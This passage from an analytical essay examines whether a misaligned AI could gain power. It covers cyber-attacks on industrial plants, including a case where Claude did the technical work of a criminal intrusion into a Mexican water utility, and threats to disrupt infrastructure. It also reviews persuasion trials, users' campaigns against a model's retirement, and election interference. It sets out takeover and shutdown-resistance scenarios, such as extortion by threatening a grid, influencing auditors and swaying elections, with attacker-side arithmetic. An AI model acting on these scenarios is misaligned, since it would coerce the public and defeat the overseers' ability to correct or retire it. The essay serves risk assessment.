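On a real network the attempts would not be independent, because an alarm set off by one could alert defenders to the next. The ranges are easier than real networks mainly because they have no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. CAISI adds that *The Last Ones* contains an intentional attack path, so a way through always exists, whereas an intruder in a real plant may search for a connection that doesn't exist. AISI says it can't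 tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building ranges with active defences.

Later models have probably weakened some of these reservations. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security company Irregular, also found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Its score for evasion was 52%, against 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score is a fair guide, models have recently improved more at breaking in than at going unnoticed. An intruder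 would need both abilities to stay in a plant's systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but whose release was not followed by catastrophe. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicted immediate disaster. It tells us less about what the models could do, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse and most people who use such models don't want to sabotage a waterworks.

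These network tests provide little evidence about process knowledge. Frenos, a cybersecurity firm, tried to measure planning for industrial targets specifically. It ran 16,980 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan from information Frenos supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives success rates of 89.5% to 92.9% for the three best models. However, their rates of complete success were only 17.9% to 31.9%, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish report on the same study. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, and its results are hard to check because it did not name the models.

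### AI in real intrusions

The best-documented attempt by an AI system on a utility's controls took place in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. An unidentified person or group was using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government bodies and steal data. One victim was the city's water and drainage utility. According to *AI in the Breach*, an investigation by the industrial security firm Dragos, Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that it revised as the intrusion went on. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the intruder had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

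While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the utility's industrial systems. It identified the server's purpose and marked it as a valuable target, although the intruder had not previously shown interest in the plant's controls. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control network.

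Claude recognised a gateway from its documentation, which is a long way from knowing which valve setting will destroy a compressor. Help Net Security goes too far in taking this as a sign that models are beginning to supply the missing process knowledge, and Dragos itself concludes that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. Claude did alert a data thief to the presence of a water plant. This could still matter a great deal, because many intruders get into office networks and never look any further.

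This was also a case of misuse. A person chose the victim and ordered the intrusion, and Claude looked for valuable targets because that was its assigned task. The case is evidence that a model can reach the edge of a control network, but not that a model would look for one unprompted.

By August 2026, five US agencies were warning that attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* lists the agencies as the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The attackers also built tools that pass for legitimate monitoring software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying their targets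 to prepare for later disruption. A month earlier, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, someone had attacked the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. That attack should not be counted as an AI case without evidence that the attackers used AI.

### Breaking a plant and running one

The attacks since 2014 support XiXiDu's point that wrecking centrifuges is very different from controlling a nuclear programme. Intruders have flooded a tank, cut power to cities and ruined compressors, but none is known to have operated a plant for their own benefit for as long as a day.

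Running a plant is harder than breaking it, mainly because a process has to stay within its limits all the time to keep running and only has to leave them once to break. Suppose running a plant takes one decision a minute and an AI system gets 99.9% of them right. Its chance of getting through a day without an error is 0.999 to the power of 1,440, or about 24%. Intruders can also break a plant by accident. The Saudi plant shut down because the intruders made a mistake, and Yeniçağ notes that industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that a failed attack can stop them.

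The calculation makes running a plant look harder than it is, though. Most errors are harmless, and the existing controllers already make most of the decisions. An AI system trying to keep a waterworks pumping could leave the controller's program alone and change only the limits that mattered for its purpose. The main difficulty would be the people on site. They can unplug the network, reload the program from a backup, or work by hand, as the operators did at Aliquippa. Reed's *Is the water safe?* describes another water plant, in Arkansas City, that switched to manual operation after an attack in September 2024 without interrupting the supply. The staff also order the chemicals and repair the pumps, so an AI system that drove them out could keep the plant running only until it needed supplies or repairs.

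Manual operation also has limits. Hammer points out that remote connections let two people run a plant that used to need six. Two people can probably keep one pumping station going by hand, but they can't operate every valve in a district, and some chemical processes change too fast for anyone to control by hand. Plants that cut staff therefore lose some of their protection against an attack on many sites at once.

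An AI system would be more likely to keep control if it had been given that control legitimately. If a company put an AI system in charge of its plant, the staff would maintain the equipment and carry out the system's instructions for as long as they believed it was doing its job. A misaligned system could pursue small aims of its own for a long time, such as supplying one customer ahead of others. If its aims grew large enough for someone to notice, it would lose control unless it could persuade the staff or their managers to go along.

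### Disruption as a threat

An AI system that could switch off a power grid but not run it might still get what it wanted by threatening to switch it off. The people who run the grid would then run it as the system demanded, so the system's limited control over machines would give it control over people.

Criminals already extort money from industrial companies without taking over their control systems. In May 2021, a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut down its pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The gang never controlled the pipeline and did not know how to run one.

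However, the company was paying the gang for a key that would help undo damage already done, whereas someone who threatens to wreck a plant can offer only a promise not to. Let D be the cost of the damage, p the chance that the attack happens if the owner refuses, q the chance that it happens even if the owner gives in, and C the cost of giving in. An owner who cares only about expected cost should give in if (p − q) × D is greater than C. With damage of $50 million, p at 80% and q at 10%, it would be worth paying up to $35 million. But the threat also alerts the owner, who can then search the network, disconnect the controllers and put someone next to the valve. If this brings p down to 20%, the most it would be worth paying is $5 million.

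An attacker could make the threat more believable by wrecking one plant first. That would show the other owners what to look for, though they might not be able to act on it quickly. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department, according to Hammer. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical utility may have one person looking after everything from email to the controllers in the treatment plant. A threat against a thousand such utilities would be harder to defuse than a threat against one large power station, even if each utility mattered much less.

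States evidently think hidden access is worth having. Hammer cites a US finding from 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. This shows that access can last for years if nobody uses it. It is weaker evidence that the access would survive an open threat. A state that makes such a threat also has an army and diplomats to back it up.

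An AI system's demands can also give it away. It could pose as a criminal gang and ask for money, but if it demanded that a company keep a certain model running or give that model more computers, investigators would know which machines to switch off. Carrying out a threat to black out a whole country would also shut down the AI system's own data centres unless they had independent power. A long-running demand gives engineers time to find and close the intruder's access, so the threat is much better suited to extracting a payment or causing a delay than to making people obey for years.

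## How well do AI systems persuade people?

An AI system that can't run a plant by itself could try to persuade the staff to run it as the system directs. Researchers have used large randomised trials to test how well AI systems change people's minds, mostly in text conversations about politics. In the most recent trials, AI systems were more persuasive than professional fundraisers and champion debaters. But nobody in these trials risked losing a job or going to prison by going along with the AI system.

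### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, which might chat with a model about a harmless topic instead. The persuasive effect is the persuasion group's average final rating minus the control group's.

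Suppose both groups start at 45, the persuasion group ends at 57 and the control group ends at 47. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because ratings would have risen by two points anyway. Some people may have changed their answer after reconsidering the question, for example. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

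On a 100-point scale of agreement, an average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, in which case someone who went from 20 to 30 would still disagree. It could also mean that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement and nobody else moved.

Researchers can also have some participants read a fixed message instead of chatting, to test whether conversation makes the AI system more persuasive. They can compare the system with human persuaders doing the same task, and follow up weeks or months later to see how much of the effect lasts. A trial can measure behaviour, such as whether participants sign a petition or donate money, but most have measured only attitudes.

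### Chatbots and political opinions

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

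*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study is probably the better guide to whether conversation helps, since a difference of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin, David Rand and others tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai's 2025 commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

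In the study, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Cornell University's account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous elections. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

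The effects were thus smallest on the question Americans had probably thought about most. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that a chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they view their own. An AI system would presumably persuade an engineer who has no opinion about a software update more easily than one who has already decided against it.

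### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the British study, tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The models had at most the person's initial opinion and reasons, plus nine items such as age, gender and party. This is good evidence that crude political targeting adds little persuasion. It is weaker evidence about a system that has read someone's private messages for years, and much of the worry about AI persuasion is about systems that know their target's weaknesses.

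Training for persuasion worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average for two open models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models that their developers had already refined gained much less.

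Larger models were also more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A developer might therefore unintentionally make a model more persuasive by changing how it trains the model to talk.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the voter study, chatbots also became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

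Many of the chatbots' claims were wrong. In the British study, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the best methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

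Lying doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims. They still matter for safety, because people are bad at noticing them. In a later study of expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the other side had lied.

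People also seem to respond more to an AI system's arguments than to the fact that it is an AI. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief of theirs with a language model. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether they were told the model was an AI tool or a human expert. Persuasion suffers more when people think the AI is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and had less success with those who thought it was politically biased. An AI system with its own aims would therefore have good reason to hide them.

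In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In some conversations, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. A control group read cards with similarly one-sided information. Across 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, the model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. Using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make the model more successful. This gives some support to the view that current chatbots persuade people more by supplying information than by using psychological tricks.

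### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, which is a harder test than comparing them with a written message. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether a person or an AI system was writing to them.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, as the best could win £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

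| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes, in points | The AI systems' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

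The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters came from how much they could write. The debaters wrote 54-word replies and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Their lead disappeared, though they still argued about as well as a very good debater.

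The advantage might well shrink on the telephone, where nobody can speak five times faster than the other person can listen. A human fraudster can also paste in prepared text, which the experiment did not allow. But an AI system that argues only as well as a champion debater could still persuade more people, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Results varied greatly between those experiments, and interactive formats were more persuasive than single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues got different results, but they used newer models, real conversations and the most effective known instruction, so both findings could be correct.

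Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A system that needed someone's support for a year would have to keep talking to that person.

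### From opinions to actions

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

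*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether talking with an AI makes people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

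The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways of changing attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced more signatures, and a combination of all the strategies produced the most, adding 23.7 points. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was only 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation could still exist.

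Attitudes changed most among people who had not supported the cause, but signing increased most among people who already did. An AI system looking for help might therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to convert opponents. To find them, it would need to know what people believe, and a system with access to many people's conversations would have a lot of that information.

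### Is this superhuman persuasion?

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading better than the best humans, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. The trials support the first, weaker claim for short text conversations between strangers. To get an engineer to betray an employer, an AI system would need something closer to the second ability, unless it could find an engineer who was already willing.

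Success on easy requests is a poor guide to success on hard ones. Suppose a conversation triples the odds that someone agrees. Someone with a 50% chance of signing a petition would then have a 75% chance, while someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging a plant would have only about a 3 in 1,000 chance. We don't know whether persuasion multiplies the odds equally for easy and hard requests. I expect it to work less well on hard ones, because people who risk prison take time to think and often ask someone else.

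Attention is also harder to get outside the trials. Researchers paid participants to chat, and in the comparison with debaters the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle to changing behaviour than choosing the right technique. Rand makes a similar point in Waldron's account. A stranger who writes to a plant operator may not get a reply.

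A failed attempt can set back an AI system more than a fundraiser because the person may report it, so avoiding suspicion could matter more than being eloquent. Suppose the system approaches people one at a time, and each person helps with probability p, reports it with probability r, and otherwise ignores it. If it continues until someone helps or reports it, the chance that help comes first is p/(p + r). With p at 1% and r at 5%, that chance is about 17%. Doubling p would raise it to about 29%, while cutting r to 1% instead would raise it to 50%.

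However, many requests that would help an AI system cause harm don't look like crimes. The operator in the water works who believes that the tank is low will open the valve as part of the job. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. An auditor has to read what the system writes, and a slightly more favourable opinion might be enough to get the system approved. A small change in opinion could then lead almost directly to a harmful action. The trial results are most worrying for cases like this, although auditors, unlike the trial participants, have a duty to check what they read.

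Researchers will find it hard to test the more extreme claims. Akbulut and colleagues note that deliberately causing real harm to participants would be unethical, so experiments have to use small stakes as a stand-in for real harm.

### Trust built over days

In most trials, participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes. People do much more for someone they trust, and an AI system can build that trust over weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a small experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI system posing as human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) agreed to the AI partner's request, and four (18%) agreed to the human partner's. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it most of their messages.

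The experiment is too small to give a reliable figure for the difference. The human partners were trained university staff doing the chats as part of their work, and they recommended a different app. The result is still interesting because the AI partner wrote short messages and waited before answering, so it couldn't have won by overwhelming people with facts, as the AI systems did against the debaters. Volunteers described it as a good listener who was always interested in what they had to say. An AI system can easily be that patient with hundreds of people, which a person with a job and a family can't do.

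### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

People also become attached to systems they know are AI. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model. Many users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and some described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end access through its programming interface that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

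*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) records a Japanese user who wrote that they had cried all morning over losing a model that had felt like a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts protesting the model's loss and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27%. About 13% expressed practical dependence, for example because someone had built their work around the model. These are shares of protest posts, so they don't show how many ordinary users felt the same.

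The protest lasted and became organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and classed 6,262 of them, about 11%, as mainly about collective action. Almost as many were about users' rights and the governance of AI.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Such opposition would help a misaligned system, even if the system never asked for it, because retiring a model is one of the main ways a developer can deal with a dangerous one. Nothing in these studies suggests that GPT-4o tried to cause the protests, and users had ordinary reasons to object to losing a product they liked.

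The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. OpenAI was withdrawing an older product for commercial reasons, so it had room to compromise. If it had thought the model was dangerous, it might have been less willing to do so, and some of the protesters might have changed sides, though others might not have believed the company. The petition experiments suggest that people who already support a cause are the easiest to persuade to act, and attached users already want their model to stay. So far they have posted messages and organised campaigns, which is far less drastic than helping a model escape, but a system with millions of devoted users would need only a few who were willing to do that.

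## Could an AI system swing an election?

An AI system could swing a close election even if its average effect on people were too small to recruit a saboteur. A few thousand votes out of millions can decide such an election, and the system could try to persuade any voter, whereas to get a valve opened it would have to persuade one particular operator. Nobody has yet shown that AI changed the result of a national election, although people have used it to try.

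### What an AI system could gain

Bengio and colleagues point out that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its electricity and hardware until robots become as dexterous and common as people. Governments influence the supply of electricity and hardware. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such a system could use social media to sway public opinion, and therefore elections, to get more data centres, less regulation of AI and faster progress in robotics. Elected governments usually also control the police and the army, which they would need to close a data centre by force.

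People with an interest in AI policy already spend heavily on elections. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group reportedly spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, when he ran in a congressional primary. The sum gives an idea of how much a single seat can matter to such groups, though this was open campaigning by people.

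An AI system might have more success influencing a local election than a congressional one. Permission for a data centre may depend on a county council, and if 4,000 people vote in the council election, a lead of 0.6 percentage points is only 24 votes. But the winner would have no obligation to a secret helper and might vote against the data centre anyway. The system would have to back a candidate who already agrees with it, as human donors do.

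### From one conversation to a result

To gain a vote, a campaign message has to reach a voter, get their attention and change which candidate they prefer. That change has to last until polling day, even after the voter hears from the other side, and the voter then has to turn out.

Suppose an AI system's accounts appear in the feeds of 40% of voters, and a quarter of those voters, or 10% of all voters, get into a conversation with one. Suppose also that the conversations lead a net 9% of this group to prefer the system's candidate, and that a third of this change lasts until polling day, about the same fraction that lasted a month in the American chatbot trial. A net 3% of the group then switch from one candidate to the other.

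If r is the share of voters reached and s is the net share of them who switch to a candidate, that candidate's vote share rises by r × s. With r = 0.10 and s = 0.03, the rise is 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The margin between the two candidates moves by twice as much, 0.6 points, because the rival loses every vote the candidate gains. If 5 million people vote, a net 15,000 switch and the margin moves by 30,000 votes.

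The table is based on a hypothetical campaign that reached 10% of voters in some real contests. It shows the net share of those voters who would have had to switch sides to erase the winner's lead.

| Contest | Winning margin, in points | Net switching needed |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, US presidential election, 2000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Georgia, US presidential election, 2020 | 0.24 | 1.2% |
| Wisconsin, US presidential election, 2020 | 0.63 | 3.2% |
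| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 3.8 | 19% |
| Romanian presidential run-off, 2025 | 7.2 | 36% |

The imaginary campaign would have reversed the result in Florida and Georgia and just missed in Wisconsin. But Joe Biden would still have become president without Georgia. Polls are often wrong by several points, so an AI system also couldn't know beforehand which contests would be this close. It would have to campaign in many places to be fairly sure of changing the result that mattered.

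Changing who votes can also change the margin. A supporter who votes instead of staying at home adds one vote to the margin, half as much as a voter who switches sides, but the petition experiments suggest that such a supporter may be much easier to influence. A campaign can also keep opponents at home by spreading false information about how to vote. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, warns in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* that falsehoods spread just before voting leave little time for correction.

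Participants in most persuasion trials heard only one side, so the results leave out the effect of an opposing campaign. Voters in a presidential race hear from both sides for months. If both campaigns use equally persuasive AI systems that reach the same number of people, the effects may roughly cancel out. A referendum on an obscure question, with little money on either side, is probably easier to swing.

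s is the least known of these numbers. A social media company can count how many accounts saw a post, even if it doesn't publish the figure, but the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how those people voted. Trials have mostly measured how people rate candidates, and the chatbots in the voter study seldom changed how people planned to vote. If s were 0.3% instead of 3%, the margin would move by only 0.06 points, and only Florida's result, of the five in the table, would have changed.

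Limited reach has often weakened influence campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran with human staff in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

### The 2024 elections

AI fakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, as Schroeder and colleagues note. Many people had expected such fakes to disrupt elections that year, the first big election year after chatbots and image generators became widely available. But Meta reported that December that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined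 78 political uses of AI from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

These assessments are good evidence against the prediction that large numbers of deepfakes would decide elections. They are weaker evidence about AI-generated text, because a fact-checker can rate a video as false but may never notice that a language model wrote an ordinary-looking comment.

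### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount. Two days later, the intelligence services declassified documents about interference in the campaign, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election, according to IFES's *The Romanian 2024 Election Annulment*. *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's reasons, which included undeclared funding (Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending), misuse of social media algorithms and the "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

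The documents alleged that more than 25,000 TikTok accounts had promoted him and that someone had paid participants $381,000, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes preliminary evidence that networks of accounts produced fake engagement that triggered TikTok's search recommendations, that influencers promoted an unnamed "ideal candidate" without disclosing that it was a campaign, and that supporters used the gifts viewers can send during livestreams to amplify political content.

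TikTok's figures (2024) make the fake accounts look much less impressive. The company removed a network of 27,217 accounts, but they had only about three followers each and mainly promoted a different nationalist party, AUR. A network devoted to Georgescu had 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. TikTok has an interest in making the problem look small. Its statements are also not entirely consistent, since VSquare cites a later TikTok report that describes the large network as supporting Georgescu.

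Follower counts are also a poor measure, because the accounts in the large network posted comments rather than videos. Comments can make a video seem popular, so that the algorithm shows it to real people. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) reports that Georgescu reached 1.4 billion views on TikTok. That would be over 170 views for each of Romania's roughly 8.1 million TikTok users. Many views must have been repeated, fake or from abroad, but he clearly had a large real audience. Nobody has shown how much of that audience he owed to the fake accounts.

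Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. The campaign would have had to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the second round, assuming those votes would otherwise have gone to minor candidates or not been cast. Second and third place were 2,740 votes apart, so 1,371 people switching from the second-placed candidate to the third would have been enough to change his opponent.

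The court did not establish that the interference had changed the result, and IFES points out that this would have been hard to prove. It would have required evidence that the interference changed enough people's votes to alter the result, whereas intelligence reports tend to describe patterns and probabilities. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later set out a similar standard for invalidating elections, though it did not review the Romanian decision. JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) explains that outside influence must have affected the vote so much that the result no longer reflects the voters' will.

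It is also unclear who directed the campaign. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement for the comments but could not identify the customer. Romania's general prosecutor blamed Russia in September 2025, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). In Fakti's *Romania’s presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*, Nicușor Dan, who won the 2025 rerun, says there is compelling evidence of Russian influence but that this was not the legal reason for the annulment. His promised report on the subject had still not appeared. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open in October 2026, according to Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* (2026).

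The case is weak evidence about AI. Dobrescu's summary of the ruling mentions artificial intelligence but doesn't describe what it did, and TikTok's account of the networks involves invented personas and a paid seller, both common before language models. The case does show that discovery of a hidden online campaign may be enough to overturn an election, even if nobody proves that the campaign changed the result. This would help an AI system little if its goal were to install a particular government, but might help it a lot if its goal were only disruption or delay.

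### The US midterms of November 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the American midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted almost 300 AI-generated advertisements and found that spending on them had risen from about $50,000 to over $187 million, according to CNA. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed won after one advertisement showed him inside a Trojan horse, plotting to take over Michigan.

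Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that many of the advertisements were too absurd to work. This is plausible, but the results don't rule out a small effect. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and a half-point change in the margin caused by an advertisement would have been undetectable. The advertisements were also one-way messages from known campaigns, so they are a poor guide to what a persuasive chatbot could do in a private conversation.

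Foreign campaigns mostly failed to find an audience. The network analysis firm Graphika reported that three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used over 50 fake accounts to publish more than 150,000 posts on X, and more than 1,000 bots boosted those posts. It targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time.

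*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation with a better method. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. These outlets already had readers, so the operatives didn't have to build an audience. Most of the stories were about relations between the United States and Iran rather than the midterms, and OpenAI discovered and stopped the operation.

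Outsiders learn much of what they know about such operations from technology companies and independent monitors, whose reports offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics, according to *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026). The operations they miss may be better than the ones they detect. The US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between federal officials, the states and industry is weakening. An AI system could also try to change the vote count by hacking voting systems, but CNA cites press reports that found no sign of this in the midterms.

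### AI swarms

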